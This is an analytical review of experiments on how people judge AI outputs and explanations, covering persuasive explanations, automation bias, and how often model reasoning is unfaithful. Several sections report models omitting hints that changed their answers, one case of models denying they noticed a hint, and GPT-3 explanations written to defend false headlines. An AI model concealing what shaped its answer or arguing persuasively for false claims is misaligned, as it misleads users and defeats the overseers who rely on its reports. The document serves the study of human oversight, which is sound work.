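If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive ones should have a larger effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants read a table of facts about a student or an adult and predicted whether the student had passed a course or whether the adult earned more than a certain amount. They all saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation that the researchers had told the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

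The style of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. Persuasive explanations also increased how often people followed it, but the increase fell just short of significance. The effect seemed to taper off with extremely persuasive explanations, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off. People also took longest to read these.

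Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right. Explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones, so this difference shrank. If the pattern is real, explanations lowered d′ as well as raising the criterion. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so a new experiment needs to confirm it.

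This is also the opposite of the result on the exam problems, where d′ was higher with every kind of explanation. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Even a flawed derivation of a hard integral supplies steps that most participants couldn't work out themselves. But an explanation of a student's predicted result adds nothing to the facts already on the screen, and it may replace the reader's own thinking about them.

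### Bias towards an answer and bias towards the AI

In Benk and Miller's experiment, AI recommendations lowered people's criterion, meaning that they more readily said a theme was present, without significantly changing their sensitivity (d′). Because this criterion didn't measure how readily people rejected the AI's advice, the result doesn't directly show whether they became more willing to accept it.

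To say what this implies for catching the AI's errors, we have to consider its two possible recommendations separately.

| The AI recommends | The person rejects this by answering | Effect of a lower criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "Present" | "Absent" | Fewer rejections |
| "Absent" | "Present" | More rejections |

People who are more inclined to answer "present" accept more of the AI's "present" recommendations and overrule more of its "absent" ones. Whether they overrule the AI more or less often overall depends on how often it makes each recommendation. Benk and Miller didn't split people's decisions by whether the AI was right, so their results don't show what share of its mistakes people caught.

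Benk and Miller also found that the change in criterion developed during the task. People who received recommendations, with or without explanations, had a lower criterion in the ten test trials than in the ten practice trials, which included feedback. The criterion didn't fall for people who worked alone or who had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Sensitivity rose in every group, with the largest increase in the group that had only the tools. That group spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation. Benk and Miller suggest that a recommendation discourages the effort people need to sharpen their own judgment. This is plausible, though ten decisions per phase give only a rough estimate of each person's sensitivity.

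Some of the acceptance in all these studies has nothing to do with explanations, because people also defer to a machine that gives none.

### Arguments for false claims

An AI that argues for a false claim can do more harm than one that only asserts it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested this with 589 people. Participants rated statements such as news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw reasons for it. GPT-3 wrote the reasons by completing the phrase "This is true because" or "This is false because", so the prompt set the verdict before the model produced any reasons.

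When the AI called a false headline true without giving reasons, belief in the headline rose by 0.71 points. Giving reasons raised it by another 0.32. When the AI called a true headline false without giving reasons, belief fell by 1.72 points, and giving reasons lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, reasons increased the effect of the AI's incorrect verdict by a little over 40%.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because they changed people's ratings more. This comparison is less convincing, and the researchers hadn't registered it in advance. Someone who correctly suspects that a headline is true might first rate it a 4. An honest explanation can raise that rating by only one point, but a deceptive one can lower it by three. If people start out even slightly closer to the truth than to the opposite, deceptive explanations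 have more room to move them. The comparison between verdicts with and without reasons doesn't have this problem.

The researchers classed an explanation as logically invalid if its verdict wouldn't follow from its statements even if they were true. When the AI defended a false headline, people believed it 0.35 points less after an invalid explanation than after a valid one. When the AI attacked a true headline, the difference wasn't significant. Checking the logic doesn't help against a valid argument from a false premise, such as the one for 400 mg in the drug-dose case.

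People who scored higher on a test of resisting quick, intuitive answers were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the cause, which seems reasonable, but they measured only how much people thought they knew.

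These are average ratings, so they don't give hit and false-alarm rates, but they do show that an explanation generated to defend a wrong answer can sway readers more than the wrong answer alone. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, but the researchers selected its best explanations, so an ordinary GPT-3 explanation would probably have had less effect.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

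Explanations sometimes help people catch mistakes. In an experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts reviewed quality scores that an AI had given. They overruled 79.1% of its wrong predictions when they saw explanations, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. They followed 95.2% of its correct predictions with explanations and 92.9% without. These rates give a d′ (ability to tell correct predictions from wrong ones) of about 2.5 with explanations and 1.9 without, while the criterion (overall tendency to accept or reject predictions) hardly changed.

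Even without explanations, these people spotted errors far better than the people judging exam answers, whose d′ was 0.16 when they saw only the answer. The first group could evidently judge many of the items themselves. An explanation can help such people by pointing them to something they can check.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), and Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), connect the benefit of explanations to how much work it takes to check an answer. A person given an answer can redo the task, check the explanation, or accept the answer on trust. If checking the explanation takes nearly as much work as the task, most people will trust the answer or reject it on a hunch. An explanation helps when it makes checking much easier than starting from scratch. For example,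 checking whether a proposed route through a maze crosses a wall is easier than finding a way out. Fok and Weld think that explanations seldom make checking much easier, which would account for the many studies in which explanations don't help.

The sources that Kim and colleagues added were all real and relevant, and most were accurate, so opening one could settle whether an answer was right. When people opened at least one, they rejected 37.0% of wrong answers and 18.3% of right ones, for a d′ of 0.57. When sources were available but people opened none, they rejected 24.2% of wrong answers and 25.2% of right ones, for a d′ of about zero. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people who clicked spent about twice as long on the question. False or irrelevant sources could make things worse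 by making a wrong answer look supported.

A field experiment reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) had similar results. In it, 228 people screened 48 entries to a competition for health projects. GPT-4 recommended whether to pass or fail each entry, sometimes with a written rationale. When it recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. For objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, the rationale made no significant difference. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale. The rationale therefore influenced people most where they had no facts to check it against. Experts and non-experts responded in the same way.

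Following the AI more often can improve decisions when its advice is good. In a conference paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) found that both groups with AI help made better decisions than people working alone. But the group that saw rationales made no better decisions than the group that saw only the recommendation, even though it followed the AI more often.

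By this argument, if readers can't check an explanation, and the model writes equally convincing ones for right and wrong answers, the explanation should mainly make readers more willing to accept the answer. Those conditions describe the tests of length and of explanations without sources. If the explanation contains a claim that readers can check quickly, and that claim is more often false when the answer is wrong, d′ should rise. If readers could have judged the answer themselves, an explanation may reduce d′ by giving them a reason not to try.

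The exam problems offer some support for the last prediction. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 61.5% with two-sided arguments. When they thought they might solve it given more time, they did better with two-sided arguments (64.0%) than with the answer alone (47.4%). These percentages are based on few judgments, and participants who said they knew the answer immediately did nearly as well with a summary of the reasoning (79.2%) as with the answer alone.

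Making an answer easy to check helps reviewers judge whether it is correct, but doesn't necessarily help them learn why the AI gave it. In the drug-dose case, a link to the label would let a reviewer reject 400 mg within seconds, but it wouldn't reveal the professor's influence on the answer, whether the dose was right or wrong.

### What readers think an explanation tells them

Many readers take an explanation as an account of how the model reached its answer, even when it can't be one. After each exam problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the model got its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of R1's original written reasoning. If participants had been judging faithfulness, the order should have been almost the reverse. A different model, DeepSeek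 V3, wrote the one-sided arguments to defend R1's answers. R1's own reasoning may also have been unfaithful, but R1 at least produced it while working towards the answer.

People who found the written reasoning helpful also accepted nearly everything. The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts.

| Was the written reasoning helpful? | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
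|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 of 51 | 7 of 62 | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| No | 38 of 49 | 18 of 38 | 0.82 | −0.35 |

The difference in criterion is about seven times its standard error, while the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance. This doesn't prove that a feeling of understanding causes people to accept answers, because participants gave the rating after their judgment. Some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right. Either way, a reviewer's report of having understood the model is poor evidence that they checked the answer carefully.

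Kim and colleagues found similar beliefs when they watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them to think aloud. Nine thought its responses at least partly showed how it had arrived at its answers. Some pointed to the sources, and others to the step-by-step mathematics. The three people who firmly rejected the idea all knew a lot about language models.

Sharma and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Why Would You Suggest That?* People who saw one response at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with faithful ones, according to Palod and colleagues. The study measured trust rather than decisions to flag an explanation, so it doesn't give a d′ for unfaithfulness. But its setup resembles ordinary review, where people usually see one explanation at a time, with no faithful version to compare it with.

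## Automation bias in the review of AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking because a machine produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result: people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice.

Complacency is a related problem among people who monitor automated systems. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of complacency and automation bias. It finds that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and it argues that attention also contributes to automation bias. A reviewer might therefore accept a wrong answer out of trust in the machine, inattention, or both.

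The experiments below measure how people respond to wrong outputs, not to unfaithful explanations.

### Demanding more evidence or gathering less

In signal detection terms, a reviewer who defers to an AI may read as carefully as before but require more evidence before flagging an error, which raises the criterion c. Alternatively, the reviewer may gather less evidence, which makes faulty and sound items harder to tell apart and lowers d′.

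Suppose Amira, the reviewer in the earlier example, hears that the AI has an excellent record, and her hit rate then falls from 0.69 to 0.50. The table shows how either change could cause this fall.

| | Hit rate H | False-alarm rate F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Amira demands more evidence | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Amira gathers less evidence | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

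In the last row, Amira flags as many sound items as before, but the faulty ones now look less suspicious to her. Her criterion, c, rises even though she hasn't moved her threshold, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which are now closer together.

Researchers can distinguish these two cases by the reviewer's false-alarm rate, but not by her hit rate. Reading times, clicks and eye movements also help, because they show how much evidence she gathered. To attribute the change to the machine, researchers need a comparison in which people work alone or believe that a person produced the same output.

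### Wrong grades from a colleague or an algorithm

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether attributing a grade to an algorithm is enough by itself to change how teachers review it. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10, and said that either a colleague or an algorithm had graded it. The grade was always wrong. It was too harsh in one condition, where the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where the fair grade was 2. Teachers could work out the fair grade from a checklist that marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. They then gave their own grade.

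When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave grades an average of 1.39 points from the fair one. The algorithm label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too lenient, the average gap was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the algorithm label. This difference was not significant.

The 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between teachers, such as age and experience. The unadjusted averages in the harsh condition, 1.39 and 1.59, differ by only 14%. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the true increase could plausibly be from 8% to 36%. The interval for lenient grades includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, although a combined analysis found a significant difference between the two conditions.

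Much of the teachers' error did not depend on believing that the grade came from a machine. The harsh grade was three points too low, and the average gap was still almost half of that when teachers believed a colleague had given it. Only the additional 0.30 points when they believed a machine had given it is evidence of automation bias.

Every grade was wrong, so the experiment could not measure how often teachers reject correct grades. Goulas and colleagues argue that the experiment isolates reluctance to overrule the AI, because the checklist made the fair grade easy to infer. They are probably right, but some teachers may have read the checklist less carefully when they thought an algorithm had done the grading.

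The researchers also suggest that teachers accepted harsh grades because they saw the algorithm as competent. This is hard to reconcile with the study's data, in which teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both conditions. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so the ratings may partly reflect that choice.

The label had a significant effect on harsh grades among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but not among older, less educated or less confident teachers. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these differences are uncertain. Still, the results give no reason to expect people who are comfortable with technology to be better at overseeing it.

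### When flagging takes more work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) included correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Its 2,784 participants each saw ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, but which the researchers had chosen. Participants said whether each value was correct. The analysis covers the last seven tables, four with a wrong value and three with a correct one.

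Some participants had to enter a correction whenever they flagged a value as wrong. They flagged fewer wrong values and fewer correct ones, which is consistent with the extra work making them require more evidence before flagging a value.

The paper's abstract presents this as a harmful shortcut, but accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work (68%) than without it (66%). Accuracy did not differ in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics. Because there were four wrong values and three correct ones, accuracy can rise when the hit rate falls only if the false-alarm rate falls by more than four thirds as much. With the extra work, people therefore missed more errors, but their false-alarm rate fell by more than their hit rate did. Whether that is harmful depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

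Participants' detection rate depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of misspelled values, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to detect. If the four wrong values were one misspelling, one wrong year, one wrong category and one reporting-rule error, the overall hit rate was about 67%. Combined with overall accuracy of about 67%, this implies a false-alarm rate of about 33% and a d′ of about 0.9.

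Some of the mistakes seem to reflect missing knowledge more than deference to the AI. In one table, the AI's value was correct, but participants needed to know about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to recognise this. Only 21% of them judged the value correctly, whereas people who deferred to the AI would have accepted it.

Early mistakes by the AI did not make people noticeably more suspicious. The first three values were all wrong for half the participants and all correct for the rest, but the two groups performed about equally well afterwards. This may be because mistakes can lower trust only if people notice them.

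Feedback may strengthen the effect of early experience with an AI. *Understanding the influence of design‑related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people first completed a round in which all the AI's predictions were correct and received feedback on their performance. They then relied on the AI more and made more errors when it was wrong.

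Attitudes to AI had a clearer effect than early mistakes. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those with more negative views flagged more values. They caught more errors but also raised more false alarms, and were more accurate overall.

Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics detect errors more reliably. But the sceptics had both more hits and more false alarms, which suggests a lower criterion for flagging a value as wrong. Because most of the values were wrong, flagging readily improved accuracy on this test. The sceptics may also have been better at telling wrong values from correct ones (a higher d′), but their higher accuracy doesn't prove it.

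### Accepting wrong predictions about faces

People can make more errors with wrong advice than with no advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites Lyell and Coiera's meta-analysis of a limited number of studies, which found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgment by 26%.

Kokje and colleagues tested automation bias in face matching, in three experiments with 94, 78 and 75 people. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, usually after seeing the prediction of a face-recognition system that was right about 93% of the time. In the first experiment, they did 19.3% better when the prediction was right than when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they also did worse than their average without a prediction.

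In the third experiment, the AI's wrong predictions lowered people's performance by 29.2% compared with right ones. Showing people the AI's similarity rating for the two faces made them more certain of their decisions but didn't help them reject wrong predictions. People also rejected some correct predictions, and as a group they never outperformed the AI alone.

These differences probably overstate the harm that wrong advice does, because comparing right and wrong predictions also counts the benefit of right advice. The wrong predictions were also real errors by the system, so those faces may have been hard for people too. In the first experiment, only 14 of the 192 pairs had a wrong prediction. Comparing people's judgments of those same pairs with and without the prediction would measure the harm more accurately.

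Kokje and colleagues found a lower d′ on pairs with wrong predictions than on pairs with right ones. People may have examined those pairs less carefully, but deference alone would produce the same result.

Suppose someone can separate matching from non-matching pairs with a d′ of 2 and no bias. A prediction of "same person" lowers their threshold for answering "same" by half a standard deviation, and a prediction of "different people" raises it by the same amount. They examine every pair with equal care.

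| AI's prediction | Matching pairs called "same" | Non-matching pairs called "same" | Measured d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 93% | 7% | 3 |
| Wrong | 69% | 31% | 1 |

The person's real d′ is 2 throughout. To recover it, researchers should calculate d′ among pairs that received the same prediction. When the AI predicts "same person", this person overrules 69% of the wrong predictions and 7% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0.5. The positive criterion reflects the person's deference, measured here as reluctance to overrule the AI.

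### Where mammogram readers look

Eye tracking can help show whether people gather less evidence when they have an AI's advice. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 10 mammogram readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI, then examined the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions.

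For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on fewer points per second (0.44 with AI, 0.47 without). Taib and colleagues link the missed cancers to "reduced search effort" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

Reduced effort may have contributed, but the rate of fixations fell by only 6%, while the hit rate fell by almost half. The average fixation rate also doesn't show whether readers failed to look at a cancer or looked at it and dismissed it. Failing to look would lower d′, while dismissing a visible cancer because the AI hadn't marked it would suggest a higher criterion.

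The healthy patients' mammograms give some support to a change in criterion. In the 14 of these cases where the AI had marked a region that was not cancer, the false-alarm rate fell from 79% to 61% with AI, whereas following the marks would have raised it. With AI, readers reported fewer suspected cancers both when a cancer was present but unmarked and when there was a mark but no cancer. In the wrongly marked cases, the drop in false alarms came with slightly shorter individual fixations, 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56.

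Marks with low suspicion scores may even have reassured the readers that the regions were probably harmless. The system marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case in which the marks had scores of only 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it.

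Everyone used the AI in the second round, so the experiment can't rule out that readers would have reported fewer cancers on a second reading even without it. The AI was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, because the researchers had deliberately included many of its mistakes. Readers who trusted it as they would a normal screening tool were bound to do badly on this set.

AI can also improve how radiologists search images. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, and that they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is compatible with the results of Taib and colleagues, because concentrating on marked areas helps when the AI marks the cancer but can reduce accuracy when it doesn't.

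Experience offers some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

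### Experts who give AI too little weight

Other experts seem to make the opposite mistake and rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease. They measured accuracy against the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their judgments on average. The radiologists moved towards the AI's estimates, but gave them less weight than their accuracy justified.

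Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the AI's information too much weight relative to one's own, and automation neglect as giving it too little. By this definition, a missed error is not proof of automation bias.

Suppose an AI is right nine times out of ten, and a reviewer notices something in one of its answers that is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones. The odds that the answer is right fall from 9:1 to 9:2, so the reviewer should still accept it if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. A second reviewer underrates the AI and starts from odds of 3:1. The same evidence lowers these odds to 3:2, so this reviewer also accepts the answer. If the answer is wrong, the second reviewer has missed an error despite trusting the AI too little.

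Both findings can be true because someone can trust an AI too little overall and still miss errors that they would have caught alone. Taib and colleagues and Kokje and colleagues looked at cases where the AI was wrong separately from the rest, and any weight on its output in those cases pulls people towards a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues looked at all cases and compared the weight that radiologists gave the AI with the weight its accuracy justified.

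People in a single experiment can both reject correct AI advice and follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. The analysis covered only easy rounds, in which people could confirm the right answer by eye. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other.

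The radiologists' judgments improved when the AI was confident but got worse when it was uncertain. The harm came from treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that if the radiologists' only mistake had been giving the AI too little weight, its predictions would still have improved their diagnoses.

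Suppose disease and health seem equally likely until a radiologist sees a faint shadow, which raises the odds of disease to 2 to 1. The AI reports the same odds because of the same shadow. If its prediction adds no information, the odds should stay at 2 to 1, but a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will put them at 4 to 1. A radiologist who gives the AI somewhat less weight may still be too confident.

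People may also underuse an AI because they are overconfident in their own information. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, a researcher described a related fact-checking experiment in which this overconfidence contributed more to underuse than underrating the AI did.

Reviewers who read an AI's explanation could easily count the same evidence twice. For example, someone who is convinced by an AI's argument for a 400 mg dose may treat the AI's answer and their own agreement as two reasons to accept it, even though their agreement came from reading the AI's argument.

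## Detecting unfaithful explanations when they are rare

In many of the experiments described so far, about half the items were faulty, but unfaithful explanations may be far less common in ordinary use. When they are rare, most flags become false alarms even if reviewers judge every item as before. Rarity can also change how readily reviewers flag items.

### How often explanations are unfaithful

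Nobody knows what share of everyday AI explanations are unfaithful. The best-known figures come from experiments with planted hints. Young reports that, in work by Chen and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young tested 12 models and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

It doesn't follow that 75% of Claude's explanations are unfaithful. These rates cover only answers that a hint changed, and many ordinary prompts contain no hint. For unfaithfulness caused by hints, the base rate is the product of three shares:

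base rate = (prompts that contain a hint) × (hints that change the answer) × (changed answers whose explanation omits the hint)

Young's results supply the last two. Across the five kinds of hint written in words, models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or 34%. The reasoning left out the hint in 30% of those cases, by the stricter of two judging methods, so about 10% of answers to questions with a hint had an unfaithful explanation. The base rate would be about 1% if one ordinary prompt in ten contained a hint like these, and about 5% if half did.

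How often models omit a hint from their explanations depends heavily on the hint and the test method. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints presented as the model's own previous answer. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's test, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. As possible reasons, Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the two tests, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. If Zaman and Srivastava are right that many explanations that omit a hint are incomplete rather than false, even a well-measured omission rate overstates how many are false.

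Mehta reports that models acknowledged hints only 20.7% of the time under ordinary instructions, but this is a different measure because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had no influence to disclose. In the main experiment, models chose the hinted answer in 1,281 of 5,788 trials, and in 382 of those they didn't mention the hint. In about a third of the trials, the prompt told the models to report any hints, and they always did. All 382 cases therefore came from the other 3,819 trials, again a rate of 10%.

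The match with Young's figure may be partly luck. Mehta didn't check how each model answered the same question without the hint, so some of the 382 may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint. The paper's counts also conflict. It reports 317 cases in which a model followed the hint without mentioning it and later denied noticing it, but the reported answers to the follow-up question allow for only about 33 denials.

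Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithfulness without adding hints. They gave 15 leading models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which the correct answer to one must be yes and the other no. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the hemispheres and answered no. When they reversed the question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and often answered no again.

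The researchers asked each question ten times. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its mistakes matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on.

These figures are the closest we have to a base rate, but the questions didn't come from real users, and the test can detect only one kind of unfaithfulness. It would miss a model that followed a professor's hint, for example. Arcuschin and colleagues also can't rule out that reversing a question leads the model to use different facts, although they found signs inside at least one model that it leaned towards yes or no before the reasoning began. *Would this change your answer?* uses real conversations,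 but it searches for unexpected behaviour, so it can't show how common unfaithfulness is either. The true rate could plausibly be well under 1% for one model and task and over 10% for another.

### What a flag is worth

The predictive value of a flag is the probability that a flagged item is faulty. If p is the base rate, then:

predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The numerator is the share of all items that are both faulty and flagged, and the denominator is the share that the reviewer flags.

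An explanation that conceals an influence usually does so by omitting it, so the rates that Park and colleagues measured for omitted steps are a reasonable starting point. Their readers flagged 39.4% of texts with an omission and 15.5% of sound ones. The table shows the expected results if a reviewer with these rates checked 1,000 explanations.

| Base rate | Faulty items | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Predictive value of a flag |
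|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 197 | 303 | 78 | 72% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 30 | 147 | 12% |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 153 | 2.5% |

The reviewer's skill and readiness to flag are the same in every row. At a base rate of 1%, someone following up the flags has to investigate about 157 explanations to find 4 faulty ones, and the reviewer misses 6 others.

A flag multiplies the odds that an explanation is faulty by H/F, which is about 2.5 here. Even odds become 2.5 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 2.5 to 99. Acceptance is also weak evidence, since at a base rate of 1%, an explanation that this reviewer accepts still has a 0.7% chance of being faulty.

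Even with much better detection, most flags would be wrong if only 1% of explanations were faulty. Park and colleagues' readers caught 69.0% of contradictions, but only about 4% of their flags would be right at that base rate. The people who checked short solutions for Lim and colleagues found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of sound solutions, so only 11% of their flags would be right. For half of all flags to be right, the hit rate (H) must be 99 times the false-alarm rate (F). A reviewer who catches 39.4% of faulty explanations could then flag only 0.4% of sound ones, which requires a d′ of about 2.4 instead of 0.75.

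These rates come from visible flaws. If unfaithful explanations read exactly like faithful ones, a flag would be worth nothing at any base rate.

### When flagging is worth the cost

Whether it is worth investigating 157 explanations to find 4 faulty ones depends on how bad each kind of error is. The earlier formulas take this into account and give the best threshold, both as a likelihood ratio β and as a criterion c.

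If both errors are equally bad, the best criterion is the one that maximises accuracy. At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 sound explanations for each faulty one, so β is 99, and with a d′ of 0.75 the best criterion is about 6.1. A reviewer using that criterion would flag fewer than one in 100 million faulty explanations, so in practice they would never flag anything. Someone who accepted all 1,000 explanations unread would be 99% accurate, while the reviewer in the table is 84% accurate. Accuracy is therefore a poor goal for someone whose job is to catch rare faults.

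The reviewer in the table has a criterion of 0.64, which corresponds to a β of 1.61. At a base rate of 1%, this threshold is best only if a miss is about 61 times as harmful as a false alarm. At 5%, a miss would have to be about 12 times as harmful.

A ratio of 61 isn't extreme in the drug-dose case, where missing an unfaithful explanation could harm a child. But a miss does no immediate harm when the professor's hint happens to favour the right dose, so the average harm from a miss depends on how often unfaithful explanations come with wrong answers.

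Suppose a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The best threshold is then close to the midpoint between the curves, where the reviewer would flag about 36% of all explanations and catch 65% of the faulty ones. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the errors on 1,000 explanations would total about 706 units, compared with 990 for flagging everything unread and 1,000 for flagging nothing. With a d′ of 0.75, even ideal use of the reviewer's judgment removes less than 30% of the harm.

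### Why people miss rare targets

These calculations keep the hit and false-alarm rates fixed, but people's rates change when targets become rare. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did (described in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

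Experts at work also miss more targets when the targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the 100 cases as a single set, half of which had cancer. Readers missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work than in that set.

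If d′ stays the same, a rise in misses from 7% to 30% means that people raised their threshold by about 0.95 standard deviations. This may be reasonable, because the best threshold also rises as targets become rarer. To maximise accuracy, someone with a d′ of 3 should raise their threshold by about 1.5 standard deviations when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%. The change does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

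*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches with a target in 1–30% of trials and searches with a target in 40–60%. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of people's scores.

| Measure | Hedges' g (medium minus low prevalence) | 95% confidence interval |
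|---|---|---|
| Criterion c | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |

The negative value for the criterion means that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. The change in c was 1.8 times the usual spread between people, not a rise of 1.80 in c itself. The difference in sensitivity was not significant, so rarity did not clearly make people worse at recognising a target.

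The direction of this effect seems secure, but its average size may be overestimated. Smaller studies reported larger changes, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely reason. They also left out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the publications contained too little data. The criterion shifted more when prevalence dropped more, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

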